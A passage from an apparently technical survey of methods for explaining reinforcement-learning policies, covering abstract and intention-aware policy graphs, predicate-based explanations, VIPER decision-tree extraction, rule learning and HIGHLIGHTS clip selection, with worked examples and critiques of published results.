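It is better to start by choosing the smallest difference in average value that matters, δ, and then set ε below δ√(p₀p₁) for the rarest feature of interest. For evenly split features, this bound is δ/2. In the example, ε = 0.5 was low enough because the difference was 2, but a difference of 1 would have gone unnoticed. The right ε also depends on the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward doubles every importance. Zien and colleagues recommend dividing the importances by the standard deviation of the model's output before comparing models, which would also make it easier to reuse a value of ε across agents.

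If ε is very low, errors in the trained network's value estimates can add nodes that reflect no difference in behaviour, because the algorithm will split on any feature the errors happen to vary with. It is sensible to build the graph at several thresholds and see which nodes persist. When the policy and environment are both deterministic, the graph can also be checked directly, since any arrow with a probability between 0 and 1 must start from a node containing states with different futures.

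### Reading off an explanation of one decision

The splits also provide local explanations. The program records which features it used to create each node, and these features and the action determine which states belong to the node. For example, an agent that holds items 2 and 3 is in the second "make 4" node, which the algorithm created by splitting on item 3. The explanation would be, "The agent makes item 4. Because it has item 3, it will make item 1 next and finish. Item 2 makes no difference." The current action comes from the node, the reason from the split, and the forecast from the arrows.

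The list of split features can be incomplete, however. Topin and Veloso write that the agent is oblivious to changes in features outside the list, but this agent would make item 1 immediately if given an item 4, a feature that no split used. No split used it because the initial sorting by action had already separated the states with item 4 from those without it. Their formal membership rule is correct, since it requires the action to be the same, but a person who reads only the list of splits would miss the feature that most directly determines the action.

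The remedy is to add to a node's description the features that have the same value throughout the node. Topin and Veloso appear to do this in an example with eight items, where they describe one node as the states in which the agent has items 2 and 3, the prerequisites of the final item. An optimal agent attempts the final item only when it has both, so every state in the group includes them from the start and no split could have picked them out. Some constant features will be irrelevant, and a user can test a doubtful one by flipping it and running the policy again.

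Like Beechey and colleagues' Shapley values, FIRM can assign importance to a feature that the network doesn't use. Zien and colleagues designed FIRM to account for correlations between features. If two inputs nearly always agree and the model uses only the first, FIRM gives almost the same importance to both. They regard this as an advantage because it can reveal a pattern that the model picks up only indirectly.

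### Results on PrereqWorld

Topin and Veloso generated 100 random PrereqWorld domains for each data point in their experiments. They added prerequisites at random and kept the expected number of actions needed to finish within 10% of twice the number of items. They computed every policy and value function with value iteration rather than a neural network. Value iteration repeatedly updates the value of every state until the values stop changing, which requires full knowledge of the environment's transitions and rewards. The policies were therefore optimal and the values exact, so the results don't show how well the method works with a trained network's errors.

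The first experiment tested local explanations in domains with 15 items, each with 32,768 states. The algorithm received transitions from only some of the unfinished states, then classified each feature as important or unimportant in 1,000 states per domain. With transitions from 10% of the unfinished states, it classified over 93% of the features correctly. With 80%, it reached 98.7%, both with and without randomness. Topin and Veloso attribute the remaining errors to the order of the splits, since the algorithm always splits on the feature with the largest importance first and never revises earlier splits.

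These figures suggest that the splits capture patterns that hold beyond the logged states, but the figures are hard to judge without a baseline. If only three of the 15 features mattered in a typical state, a program that labeled every feature unimportant would be right 80% of the time.

The second experiment used the graphs to predict the agent's actions several steps ahead. The algorithm received half of the unfinished states, and the researchers compared the predicted distribution of actions with the true one over 1,000 trajectories per domain. The predictions were consistently correct without randomness, but with it, accuracy fell steadily as the horizon grew, even when ρ was small. Because accuracy did not drop sharply, Topin and Veloso took the result as a sign that treating the graph as a Markov chain is reasonable.

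The perfect score without randomness is hard to reconcile with the four-item factory, where the same setting, ε = 1, produces a coin-flip. Larger domains may have differences in value wide enough to force the necessary splits, or the researchers' program may have applied the threshold differently from the pseudocode. Implementing the method from the paper with ε = 1 may therefore not reproduce the result.

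The third experiment measured graph size. As the number of items rose from 5 to 30, the number of states rose from 32 to 1,073,741,824, while the number of nodes grew more slowly than the number of items. Topin and Veloso concluded that a graph's size depends more on how many actions the task takes than on how many states it has. The way they generated the domains favours this result, because a domain with a billion states still took only about 60 actions to finish. A task that requires many different plans for different states could produce a much larger graph.

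### States that look alike but lead to different futures

PrereqWorld suits grouping by value because each unfinished step carries a penalty of 1. A state's value therefore depends on how many steps remain, and states with equal values at least share the same distance from the goal. With other rewards, states with equal values may have much less in common. For example, the drone's four coins can be worth the same as one larger reward at step 1. If the drone moves down in both cases, the algorithm cannot use value to separate them. Yau, Russell and Hadfield's work on recording intended outcomes starts from the same ambiguity.

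Even in PrereqWorld, a small change to the rules creates the problem. Suppose item 1 requires items 2 and 3, which each require item 4. An agent with only item 2 makes item 4, then item 3, then item 1. An agent with only item 3 makes item 4, then item 2, then item 1. Both states have a value of −2 and lead to "make 4" first, so if the group contains only these two states, items 2 and 3 both have importance 0. At any threshold, the graph then shows "make 2" and "make 3" as equally likely next actions. If the log also contains the state with no items, whose value is −4, the importances rise to 0.47, and a threshold below that separates all three states. The graph's correctness can therefore depend on whether the log includes a third state.

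Stricter definitions of similarity don't always help. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also describes states by binary features, which it calls concepts, and warns that grouping by these features may merge states that differ in their dynamics or value. It therefore requires states in the same group to have nearly the same Q-value for each action under the best policy. In the altered factory, the two states pass this test because making item 4 is worth −2 in both, and every other action has no effect and is worth −3.

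*TripleTree* (Bewley and Lawry, 2020) groups states with a decision tree that takes into account the agent's action, the state value and the change in state from one step to the next. The user sets the weight of each. Including the change in state helps separate, for example, a car moving left from a car moving right when both have the same value. In the altered factory, however, both states change in the same way at the next step, gaining an item 4, and diverge only one step later.

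A more reliable check is to divide each node's transitions by each feature the algorithm did not split on, one feature at a time, and see whether the two groups lead to different nodes. In the original factory at ε = 1, the "make 4" transitions with item 3 all lead to "make 1", and those without it all lead to "make 3". The check also exposes the fault in the altered factory, and it needs no new data. It works in random environments too, where a fractional probability alone doesn't reveal a fault because some of the branching comes from the environment itself.

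### Features that matter only together

Because APG Gen considers one feature at a time, it can miss a combination. Imagine a robot whose exit door is open only when two wall switches are in the same position. From where it stands, the robot always moves forward. The state value is −1 if the door is open and −3 if it is shut and the robot has to take a longer route. If the log contains each of the four switch settings once, the averages are:

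| Feature | Average value when up | Average value when down | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch A | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| Switch B | −2 | −2 | 0 |

The outcome depends on the exclusive-or of the two switches, so each switch has an importance of 0 on its own. No threshold will make the algorithm split the group, even though a split on either switch would raise the other's importance to 1. Comparing arrows for one switch at a time wouldn't reveal the fault either, because half the transitions lead to the open door whichever way that switch points. If some settings appeared in the log more often than others, the switches might receive some importance, but only by accident.

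FIRM itself can handle this case, because Zien and colleagues define it for any feature that can be computed from the input, including combinations of features. Adding the feature "the switches are in the same position" gives an importance of 1 and the correct split. However, it is hard to know which combinations to add. Fifteen features form 105 pairs, so adding one combined feature for each pair would raise the total to 120 and multiply the worst-case running time by 64.

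### Why longer forecasts lose accuracy

Grouping states can break the Markov assumption even when the original environment satisfies it. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a minimal example in which state 2a leads to state 3 and state 2b leads to state 4. Once 2a and 2b are merged, the current group no longer determines the next state, which also depends on how the agent got there.

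The factory graph at ε = 1 shows how this affects a forecast. An agent that has just made item 3 needs two more actions, "make 4" and "make 1". In the graph, it returns to the shared "make 4" node, where it has a 50% chance of making item 3 again, and this loop can repeat without limit. Counting from "make 3", the true plan takes three actions, but the graph predicts an average of five. Each arrow is correct as an average over the logged transitions, but chaining them produces an error because the graph doesn't record that the agent already has item 3.

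Topin and Veloso acknowledge this approximation and suggest that the average transition probabilities are the likely cause of the steady decline in their forecasts. A user can trust the probability of one transition more than that of a long path, particularly one that passes through nodes with several outgoing arrows.

### Agents that see pixels

An agent that plays from a screen image has no binary features, so someone has to supply them, which Milani and colleagues list as an assumption of the method. Numbers and categories are easy to convert. Zien and colleagues suggest using one bit for each category and, for an ordered quantity, one bit for each possible value, showing whether the quantity is below it. For an image, the developer needs detectors that turn a frame into statements such as "the ball is to the left of the paddle". A wrong detector produces a wrong graph even if the agent,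 its value function and the log are sound.

The choice of features also limits what the graph can show. If no feature records whether a ghost is nearby, the algorithm can't separate states with a nearby ghost from the rest unless the agent acts differently in them. Without that separation, the graph will leave out ghosts, just as it would for an agent that ignores them. Before concluding anything from a missing feature, a reviewer should check that the algorithm could have split on it.

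### Later tests on trained networks and on people

Topin and Veloso reported no test with human readers but said a user study was under way. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) noted that the evidence for the graphs' readability was purely computational and that human experiments were needed.

McCalmon, Le and colleagues (2022) objected in *CAPS* that the nodes of an abstract policy graph have no descriptions in words, and that the graphs can become too large when the policy is stochastic or the environment is big. Their competing method builds a graph by clustering states and labels each node with a sentence made from phrases that users provide.

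Liu, McCalmon and colleagues (2023), in *A novel policy-graph approach with natural language and counterfactual abstractions*, compared CAPS with APG Gen in five environments, using agents trained by PPO, a common method that produces stochastic policies. They measured fidelity as the share of about 2,000 steps in which the agent took the action that the graph predicted. CAPS matched or beat APG Gen in every environment except Cliffworld. The policy there was close to deterministic, and they say that APG Gen's tendency to memorise pairs of states and actions did no harm. The comparison disadvantages APG Gen, which was designed for deterministic policies.

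The human test used Mountain Car, in which a car has to rock back and forth in a valley to gain enough speed to climb out. Online workers saw one frame of the task and a graph. They had to say which node matched the frame and then which action the agent would probably take next.

| Graph shown | Answers | Correct node | Correct action |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | – | 3% |
| Abstract policy graph | 39 | 3% | 28% |
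| CAPS | 46 | 78% | 87% |

Only one of the 39 people shown an abstract policy graph found the right node. The researchers then revealed the correct node to everyone before asking about the action, but only 28% answered correctly. The car has three possible actions, so random guessing would be right about 33% of the time. People without a graph did far worse than that, probably because the obvious choice, accelerating towards the flag, is wrong.

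The result is strong evidence against showing people an unlabelled graph, but it doesn't isolate the effect of APG Gen's groups, because the two graphs also differed in their labels and layout. APG Gen can describe each node using its splits and constant features, but the study left these descriptions out. In another user study, *xSRL* (2024) found that policy graphs, including those made by CAPS, helped people understand high-risk situations more clearly than explanations of single decisions did. This suggests that people can use policy graphs when they understand the information in the nodes.

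Explaining several agents that work together is a further difficulty. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) used abstract policy graphs as its baseline, showing one graph per agent side by side with the most likely sequence of tasks highlighted. People answered questions about coordination better with the study's own summaries, which were designed to show how the agents' tasks fit together. However, their ratings showed only a limited preference for those summaries, possibly because the graphs' flowchart layout was familiar. How clear people find a graph may therefore be a poor measure of how much they understand from it.

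## Building policy graphs from human-chosen predicates and reading intentions off them

APG Gen needs the agent's value function to decide which states belong together. An auditor who can only watch the agent act has no value function, but can still build a graph by choosing in advance how to describe states. The descriptions are predicates, yes-or-no features such as "the robot holds a part". States that agree on every predicate form one node. The arrows come from counting logged transitions, as in APG Gen, but separately for each action a that takes the agent from node s to node s′:

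P(s′, a | s) = count(s, a, s′) / count(s)

Building a policy graph requires only a record of states and actions. *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation* (Hayes and Shah, 2017) uses human-chosen predicates to explain three types of robot controller: hand-written conditional logic, reinforcement learning with a table of values, and deep reinforcement learning.

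Each added yes-or-no predicate can double the number of nodes, and the log must cover the nodes often enough to give reliable counts. But with too few predicates, states that the agent treats differently end up in the same node. In *Intention-aware policy graphs*, Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024) therefore advise keeping the full original log so that the designer can change the predicates and recount.

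### Answering questions with a short formula

Hayes and Shah's system answers three kinds of question: when the robot takes an action, what it will do in given circumstances, and why it didn't do something. An invented delivery robot with three predicates serves as an example. The last row of the table covers four states.

| Holds a part | South of delivery area | Person in the way | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
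| no | no | no | go to the shelf |
| no | yes | no | go to the shelf |
| yes | no | no | move south |
| yes | yes | no | move north |
| either | either | yes | wait |

To answer "When do you wait?", the program collects the states in which the robot waits and looks for the shortest formula that is true in all of them and false in the others. It does this with the Quine–McCluskey algorithm, a standard procedure for simplifying logical formulas by merging descriptions that differ in only one predicate. The four waiting states are 001, 011, 101 and 111, where 1 means true and 0 means false.

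1. 001 and 011 differ only in the second predicate and merge into 0–1. In the same way, 101 and 111 merge into 1–1.
2. 0–1 and 1–1 differ only in the first predicate and merge into ––1.

Only the third predicate is left, and a template turns it into a sentence saying that the robot waits when a person is in the way. To answer "What will you do when you hold a part?", the program selects the states in which the robot holds one and describes the action in each. To answer "Why didn't you move north?", it looks for differences between the current state and those in which the robot does move north. If the current state is 111, the only such state is 110, so the program answers that a person is in the way.

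That answer describes a difference between logged states. It doesn't show that the robot would have moved north if the person had left. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues point out that such a claim requires a causal model as well as counts.

Gaps in the log also change the answers. If the robot never met a person while it was empty-handed and south of the delivery area (011), the other three waiting states reduce to "a person is in the way, and the robot holds a part or is not south of the delivery area". The extra condition appears only because the log lacks state 011. The algorithm can instead count unseen states as either waiting or not waiting, whichever gives the shorter answer. This restores "a person is in the way", but applies it to a situation nobody has observed.

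Exceptions are worse, because if the robot occasionally waited for no reason in each of the other four states, the formula for waiting would cover all eight states and simplify to one with no conditions.

### Turning the text back into rules

This failure occurs in practice. Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, labelled each feature "low" or "high" and got no answer at all from Hayes and Shah's method in two of four tasks, CartPole and Mountain Car, because every combination of labels occurred. They keep the questions but replace the exact formula with a list of frequent conditions:

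1. For each feature, train a small decision tree to predict the agent's action, and use its splits as the boundaries between "low", "medium" and so on.
2. Select the logged states that bear on the question, with a language model that turns the question into a database query.
3. Sort these states into clusters of similar states.
4. In each cluster, keep the most common states until they cover a set share of it (70% in the later experiments).
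5. Report every predicate that has the same value in all the states kept.

A template writes the sentence. The language models that Terra and colleagues tried for this job left out some of the information.

They then check the text by converting it into rules that choose actions. Each condition a state meets adds to an action's total according to how often the agent took that action when the condition held, and the rules choose the action with the highest total. If a state meets no condition, the rules use the nearest one. They can then measure how often the rules match the agent's actions on the logged steps, and how much reward the rules earn when used in place of the agent.

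In Mountain Car, rules with five levels per feature agreed with the agent on about 92% of steps and got the car up the hill in some episodes. In CartPole, where a cart must balance a pole, two-level rules agreed on about 73% of steps but earned only about 17% of the highest score. The rules also failed in LunarLander, a landing task. Terra and colleagues blame the failures on a few wrong actions in critical states.

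Their fourth task, tilting the antennas of seven mobile-phone base stations, shows why rules need to be tested on both reward and agreement with the agent's actions. Rules that matched 80% of the agent's actions earned 0.505 per step, while rules that matched only 70% earned 0.544, close to the agent's own 0.554. A high reward doesn't show that the rules describe this agent. The agreement figures may also be somewhat too high, since they come from the same log that produced the rules.

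### Clusters first, words afterwards

When predicates define the nodes, a poor choice of predicates distorts the whole graph. CAPS, by McCalmon and colleagues, groups states first and uses the person's predicates only to label the groups, so a poor choice spoils the labels but not the arrows. But CAPS needs more access to the agent, because for each of up to 500 steps it records the state, the action, the state value and the entropy of the policy's action probabilities, which measures how evenly the policy spreads probability across actions.

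The clustering algorithm, CLTree, scatters artificial points evenly among the real ones and trains a decision tree to tell the two apart. The regions that the tree marks off as real become the clusters. Cutting the tree at different heights gives coarser or finer graphs, and CAPS picks the height with the lowest value of

value error + average action entropy + α × number of nodes

The value error is the average, over all nodes, of the squared difference between a node's mean state value and the discounted mean value of the nodes that follow it. The action entropy is zero when the agent takes the same action throughout each node, and α sets the penalty for size. The published formula for the value error omits the reward for the step. In a task with a reward of −1 per step, even a perfect grouping would therefore have an error of about 1, so an implementer should probably add the reward.

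To label a node, CAPS keeps each predicate that is true in more than a chosen share of the node's states. It joins two predicates with "and" if they tend to be true together, and with "or" otherwise. Hayes and Shah's stricter rule keeps a predicate only if it holds in every state of the group. For one CartPole node, that rule produced no label, while CAPS described the pole as standing and the cart as moving left or right, on the left or in the middle. However, a CAPS label can be false for some states in its node, and a label with many "or"s may rule out very little.

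In the Mountain Car test that compared CAPS with APG Gen, 70% of the people who saw a CAPS graph answered both questions correctly. The next best method, whose graph had pictures instead of words, reached 16%. Of the 36 people who found the right node in the CAPS graph, 32 also chose the right action.

### Several agents at once

When each agent has its own graph, the graphs for a team can become very large. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* built CAPS-style graphs for a search-and-rescue team of nine agents with seven tasks. The graphs had 534 nodes in total, while the paper's own summary had 8.

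The summary is a Hasse diagram. Each node is a task, labelled with the agents that carried it out, and arrows connect tasks only where their order is known. If one robot does task A, another does task B, and then both do task C together, arrows lead from A to C and from B to C. There is no arrow between A and B, because neither robot's record shows which came first.

The sizes are not directly comparable because the 534 nodes cover 100 episodes, while each diagram covers one. All 100 episodes produced different diagrams, so showing every one would take about 800 nodes. Most of the reduction in size comes from showing only a few typical episodes. In a test with 20 people, participants answered 4.25 of 6 questions correctly when shown the three most frequent plans with their likelihoods, compared with 3.1 for the side-by-side graphs.

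The same study adapted Hayes and Shah's questions to teams by separating what must happen from what may need to happen. An answer might read, "Task A must be completed before agents 2 and 4 do task C, and task B may need to be." The baseline applied the older method to each agent separately and pooled the conditions. In the search-and-rescue setting, the baseline's answers to "when" questions contained 54 conditions, compared with 9 certain and 2 uncertain ones with the new method. A second group of 21 people predicted the agents' behaviour significantly better with the new answers, for all three kinds of question. But in a warehouse with four agents and 19 tasks, all 153 conditions were uncertain, so the answers would probably be of little use to a reader.

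### From conditions to aims

The explanation "the robot moves north because it holds a part" omits the robot's aim, which is to deliver the part. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues add aims to the policy graph, still without access to the agent's network or rewards. The user first lists aims the agent might have, called desires. Each desire consists of a set of states S_d and an action a_d that fulfils the desire in those states. The researchers tested the method on Overcooked, a game in which two cooks make onion soup. For the desire to serve soup, S_d contains all states in which the agent holds soup and faces the service counter, and a_d is "interact".

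Two counts give a first check: how often the agent is in S_d, and how often it then takes a_d. If it never does, the log gives no sign of that desire. But agents spend little time in such states, so the method works backwards from them. The intention I_d(s) is the probability that an agent in state s will go on to fulfil the desire:

I_d(s) = Σ P(path) × P(a_d | last state of the path)

The sum runs over all paths from s to S_d that don't fulfil the desire on the way. Suppose the desire is to put an onion in the pot, and the (invented) counts are:

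- Facing the pot with an onion, the agent puts it in 90% of the time and turns away 10% of the time.
- Carrying an onion elsewhere, it reaches the pot 80% of the time and puts the onion down 20% of the time.
- Empty-handed, it picks up an onion 50% of the time. Otherwise the episode ends.

The algorithm starts with 0.9 for the state at the pot. It passes 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 back to "carrying". From there, it passes 0.5 × 0.72 = 0.36 back to "empty-handed" and 0.1 × 0.72 = 0.072 to the pot, since an agent that turns away may return. It adds up the contributions at each state and stops following any that fall below a cut-off ε, usually 0.0001. The totals are about 0.99 at the pot, 0.88 while carrying and 0.44 when empty-handed.

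The user then sets a commitment threshold C, and the program attributes the intention to the agent wherever I_d(s) is at least C. If the agent spends 22% of its time at the pot, 27% carrying and 51% empty-handed, the threshold has this effect:

| C | Time with an attributed intention | Chance that the agent fulfils it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 22% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 49% | 93% |
| 0.4 | 100% | 68% |

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues call the second column interpretability and the third reliability. With a lower threshold, the method explains more of the behaviour, but its explanations are wrong more often.

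"Intention" here means an outside observer's forecast based on the agent's logged behavior, whereas Yau and colleagues' intended outcomes come from what the agent itself learned to expect.

The formula has no deadline, so its results depend on the cut-off ε. In a task that goes on indefinitely, an agent that can't get permanently stuck will eventually fulfil any desire it sometimes acts on, so the true probability is 1 in every state. The cut-off keeps the computed probability below 1 by dropping long paths. With two equally likely continuations at each step, a path's probability falls below 0.0001 after 14 steps. Anyone who reports these figures should check how much they change with ε.

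The intention values support three further questions:

- **What do you intend to do?** The program lists every desire whose value reaches C.
- **How?** It moves repeatedly to the next state with the highest intention value until the agent can fulfil the desire. This gives a promising route, which may not be the agent's usual one. A second version samples routes according to their probabilities and records which succeed.
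- **Why this action?** It computes the expected change in intention, Σ P(s′ | a, s) I_d(s′) − I_d(s). In the onion example, walking to the pot raises the value from 0.88 to 0.99, so the desire explains the action. Putting the onion down lowers it to 0.44. If the expected change is not positive, the program reports the chance of an increase, in case the action was a gamble.

The Overcooked tests used graphs built from counts over 1,500 episodes and three types of desire: starting a pot, adding to one and serving soup. At C = 0.5, one agent had an attributed intention 77% of the time and fulfilled it with 91% probability. Agents that specialised in serving soup had an attributed intention only about 15% of the time. An agent that acted at random also scored high on reliability, because random moves from a few states eventually fulfil a desire, but it spent less than 0.1% of its time in those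 states. High reliability therefore means little unless the intentions also cover a fair share of the agent's behaviour.

### Intentions of a car in traffic

*Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs* (Montese, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to 830 scenes from nuScenes, a public set of recordings from an autonomous vehicle in city traffic. Each scene lasts about 20 seconds, with two frames per second. Eleven predicates, some with several values, describe the car's speed, steering and lane position and what is in front of it. They allow 122,880 combinations, but the recordings contain only about 33,000 frames, so most combinations never occur.

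The researchers wrote a list of safe desires, such as keeping to the lane or stopping for pedestrians, and a list of unsafe ones. With C = 0.5, the results were:

| Desire | Time with an attributed intention | Chance that the car fulfils it |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 75.7% | 92.0% |
| Any safe desire | 75.4% | 91.6% |
| Any unsafe desire | 6.2% | 85.9% |
| Let pedestrians use a crosswalk | 1.0% | 83.6% |
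| Ignore a stop sign | 3.2% | 90.2% |

Lane keeping accounts for most of the first two rows, and it is easy to fulfil as defined. It applies when the car is moving forward, aligned with its lane and not about to turn. Going straight, accelerating and braking all fulfil it, and a car in that position has few other options.

The intentions "approach a stop sign" and "ignore a stop sign" cover the same states. Braking or stopping fulfils the first, and any other action fulfils the second. A car that coasts for half a second and then brakes has fulfilled both, so the 3.2% stop-sign figure is not a rate of violations. At night, the car showed neither intention. Montese and colleagues suggest that its vision may be weaker in the dark, the labels may be wrong, or the night scenes may come from areas without stop signs.

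### Aims that nobody listed

In one scene, another car cuts in without signalling and the recorded car brakes. The program's explanation was that braking furthered a lane change to the left, with a 0.2 probability of raising that intention by 0.008. The obvious reason is collision avoidance, which was not on the list of desires. An attentive reader can tell from the tiny numbers, though not from the wording, that the explanation is poor.

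To address this, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues look for stretches of behaviour with no attributed intention and ask what is missing. In one Overcooked run, an agent had no attributed intention for about 80 steps. Both pots held finished soup, and the agent was waiting for a plate that its partner didn't pass, which pointed to an obstacle. Later, the agent stood beside the service counter with soup in its hands and kept turning back and forth in front of an onion. This situation was not in the graph, and the gap pointed to a real fault in the agent.

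The person's choice of predicates can hide important details in the same way, and a numerical score won't necessarily reveal the problem. In another of their examples, an agent earns a reward only for moving up at a green light, which is rare. At a red light, which is common, it picks at random among three other actions. Predicates that single out red predict the agent's actions better on average than predicates that single out green, but they merge green with yellow, so they don't distinguish the one state in which the agent can earn its reward.

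The remedy also works only if the missing aim leaves a gap in the record. If a car brakes to avoid a collision while it is aligned with its lane, the program counts the braking as lane keeping. The record then shows a fulfilled intention, so nobody has a reason to look further. Narrower definitions, such as one that excludes braking from lane keeping, help, but the person writing them has to suspect the overlap first.

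## Summarising a policy by a decision tree, rules or selected episodes

Terra and colleagues converted their text into rules to see how well the rules could replace the agent. A surrogate policy is designed from the start to stand in for the agent. It is a simpler model, usually a decision tree, that researchers train to imitate the agent so that a person can read it or a program can check it. Researchers can also convey a whole policy by showing people a few well-chosen episodes and letting them draw their own conclusions.

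### Training a tree to imitate the agent

The obvious approach is to record what the agent does and fit a tree to the record. This has two weaknesses. The tree will make mistakes, and a mistake can lead to states that the agent never visited, for which the record has no examples. Ordinary fitting also counts all mistakes equally, although some are harmless and others lose the game. VIPER, a method from Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, deals with both:

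1. Run the agent for several episodes and record the states. In later rounds, run the latest tree instead.
2. Label each recorded state with the action the agent would take there, and add it to the data from earlier rounds.
3. Weight each state by w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a), the gap between the agent's state value and the Q-value of the worst action.
4. Draw a training set from the data, picking states with a probability proportional to their weight.
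5. Fit a decision tree to this set with CART, a standard tree-fitting algorithm.
6. After the last round, test all the trees and keep the best one.

The first two steps come from DAgger, an older imitation method, and VIPER adds the weights. At the drone's starting point, where going down is worth 3.52 and going up 3.26, the weight is 0.26. If the best action in another state is worth 3 and the worst is a crash worth −10, the weight is 13, and VIPER draws that state 50 times as often. For an agent that outputs action probabilities instead of Q-values, Bastani and colleagues use the logarithms of those probabilities.

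VIPER weights each mistake by the state in which it occurs, regardless of which wrong action the tree chooses. In a state where one action causes a crash and another is only slightly slower than the best, choosing either counts as an equally bad mistake.

### How large the tree has to be

Bastani and colleagues tested VIPER on Atari Pong with a DQN that won every point. The tree's inputs were the positions and movements of the ball and paddle, because splits on single pixels would mean little. The table gives the smallest tree that reached each score, where 21 is perfect and 0 means both sides won the same number of points. Each leaf of a tree is equivalent to one if–then rule.

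| Score | Nodes with VIPER | Leaves with VIPER | Nodes with DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 16 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 64 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 385 | 7,967 |

The last point makes the VIPER tree six times as large. The size of tree needed varies greatly between tasks. A tree of three nodes (one test and two actions) earned the full reward for balancing a pole on a cart. For a simulated running robot, a tree of 9,757 nodes earned a reward of 4,014, compared with 4,189 for the network.

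*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that people can always trace the rules behind a single action in such a tree, but can't work through a deep tree themselves. If the perfect Pong tree were balanced, a single decision would take about nine tests, which is manageable, but understanding the whole policy would mean reading 385 rules. Some of these rules may be unnecessary, since *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) found that VIPER's trees don't achieve the best trade-off between size and performance.

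These figures measure reward and, as with Terra and colleagues' antenna rules, a high reward doesn't guarantee agreement with the agent. In an example from Bastani and colleagues, an agent walks left along a corridor and then turns down to collect a prize. A policy that always goes left earns nothing, although it agrees with the agent everywhere except at the turn. One that always goes right disagrees almost everywhere but reaches another prize worth nearly as much. They use the example to argue against training a tree by counting its errors. But the second policy would be badly misleading as an explanation, because it describes an agent that walks the other way. Anyone who uses a tree to explain a particular decision should at least check that it chooses the agent's action in that state.

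### What a proof about a tree covers

VIPER's main purpose was verification. In a simplified Pong with a wall in place of the opponent, a 31-node tree played perfectly in tests. But a program that checks logical formulas found that the paddle could swing back and forth and miss a ball that started near the edge of the screen. Adding one test at the top of the tree or lengthening the paddle fixed this. With either repair, the program proved in under five seconds that the tree never loses from any permitted starting state.

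The original network didn't have this flaw, though Bastani and colleagues could not tell whether it had others. A proof about the tree therefore gives no guarantee about the network, and is mainly useful to a developer willing to deploy the tree.

Such proofs also need a model of the environment. The researchers had none for Atari Pong, so they could only check how far the inputs could shift before the tree changed its action. This check took under three seconds per state. On a neural network, it took 12 to 649 seconds for four states and hadn't finished after an hour for the fifth. In the cart task, they used a linear approximation of the physics to prove that the pole stays up for the first ten steps.

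### Rules learned from examples

Inductive logic programming learns if-then rules from examples described by predicates. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues, 2026) turns each logged step into an example. Each example contains the facts that hold in the state, the action the rules should produce, and the other actions, which they should not produce. The program ILASP then looks for the shortest set of rules that fits the examples. The rules can contain variables such as distances, so one rule can cover many situations.

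In a simulated warehouse, two agents had to fetch requested shelves. One learned rule was to turn right when the agent was carrying a requested shelf and a delivery point was to the east. Another was to move forward when the agent was carrying a requested shelf and the other agent was in view to the east. Both rules are easy to read, but only the first suggests a reason for the action.

Veronese and colleagues measure the rules by their activation rate, the share of the agent's actions that the rules also produce. The overall rate rose during training from about 8% to almost 30%. It was much higher for loading a shelf than for moving. They attribute this difference to movements being interchangeable (three left turns equal one right turn), whereas nothing can replace loading. The loading rules also held up best in larger warehouses, so readers could reasonably trust them more than the movement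 rules.

A rule to move forward in every state would have an activation rate of 100% for "forward", because the rate doesn't account for cases in which the rules produce an action the agent didn't take. A report of the rate should also include how often that happens.

Rules can also be used to compare agents. In one game, two agents guard a target against an intruder. The two guards' rules led to different actions in the same situations nearly as often as a guard's rules and the intruder's did. Veronese and colleagues think the guards had divided the work, each covering a different landmark.

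### Trees that also output a plan

A decision tree normally outputs only the current action. Hirota, Sane and Paleja (2026), in *Temporally Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees*, train trees whose leaves output the next ten actions. In one version, the agent carries out only the first action, and the other nine are forecasts for the user. The first action is trained to earn reward, and the forecasts are trained to match what the agent later does. The tree is the policy itself, not an approximation of a separate network, so the first action shown is the one the agent takes, but the forecasts can be wrong.

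The trees are hard to train from scratch. The best results came from fitting a tree to a trained network and then training it further by reinforcement learning. The figures below are for a lunar-landing task with strong wind and random disturbances, in which every policy also forecast its actions. A reward of 100 counts as success.

| Policy | Reward | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Small neural network | 273 | 756 |
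| Tree fitted to a large network | 176 | 726 |
| Tree trained from nothing | 229 | 506 |
| Fitted tree, then trained further | 246 | 573 |

The forecasts make the trees harder to read. Each leaf contains a separate linear formula for every planned action, and in the calmer version of the task, adding the plan increased a tree from 50 parameters to 374. The plan itself is easier to use. Hirota and colleagues ran the planned actions through a model of the lander to predict whether it would crash. Over 96 landings, they predicted 15 of the 17 crashes, about seven steps in advance, but also gave a false alarm in 29 of the 79 safe landings. They were therefore correct 65 times, whereas always predicting a safe landing would have been correct 79 times but missed every crash.

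### Choosing clips that matter

Video requires no rules or formulas, but nobody can watch everything an agent does. HIGHLIGHTS, which Dan Amir and Ofra Amir published in 2018, selects the clips automatically. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives its importance score as

I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a)

For an agent that always takes the highest-valued action, the score HIGHLIGHTS gives a state equals VIPER's weight. HIGHLIGHTS uses it to choose what to show a person, whereas VIPER uses it to decide where a tree has to be accurate. HIGHLIGHTS records many episodes, scores the states, and cuts a short clip around each of the highest-scoring ones, up to a set number. A variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, also considers how much the clips differ, so that the summary doesn't show the same situation repeatedly. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining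 Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) adds a breakdown of the agent's expected reward to the clips.

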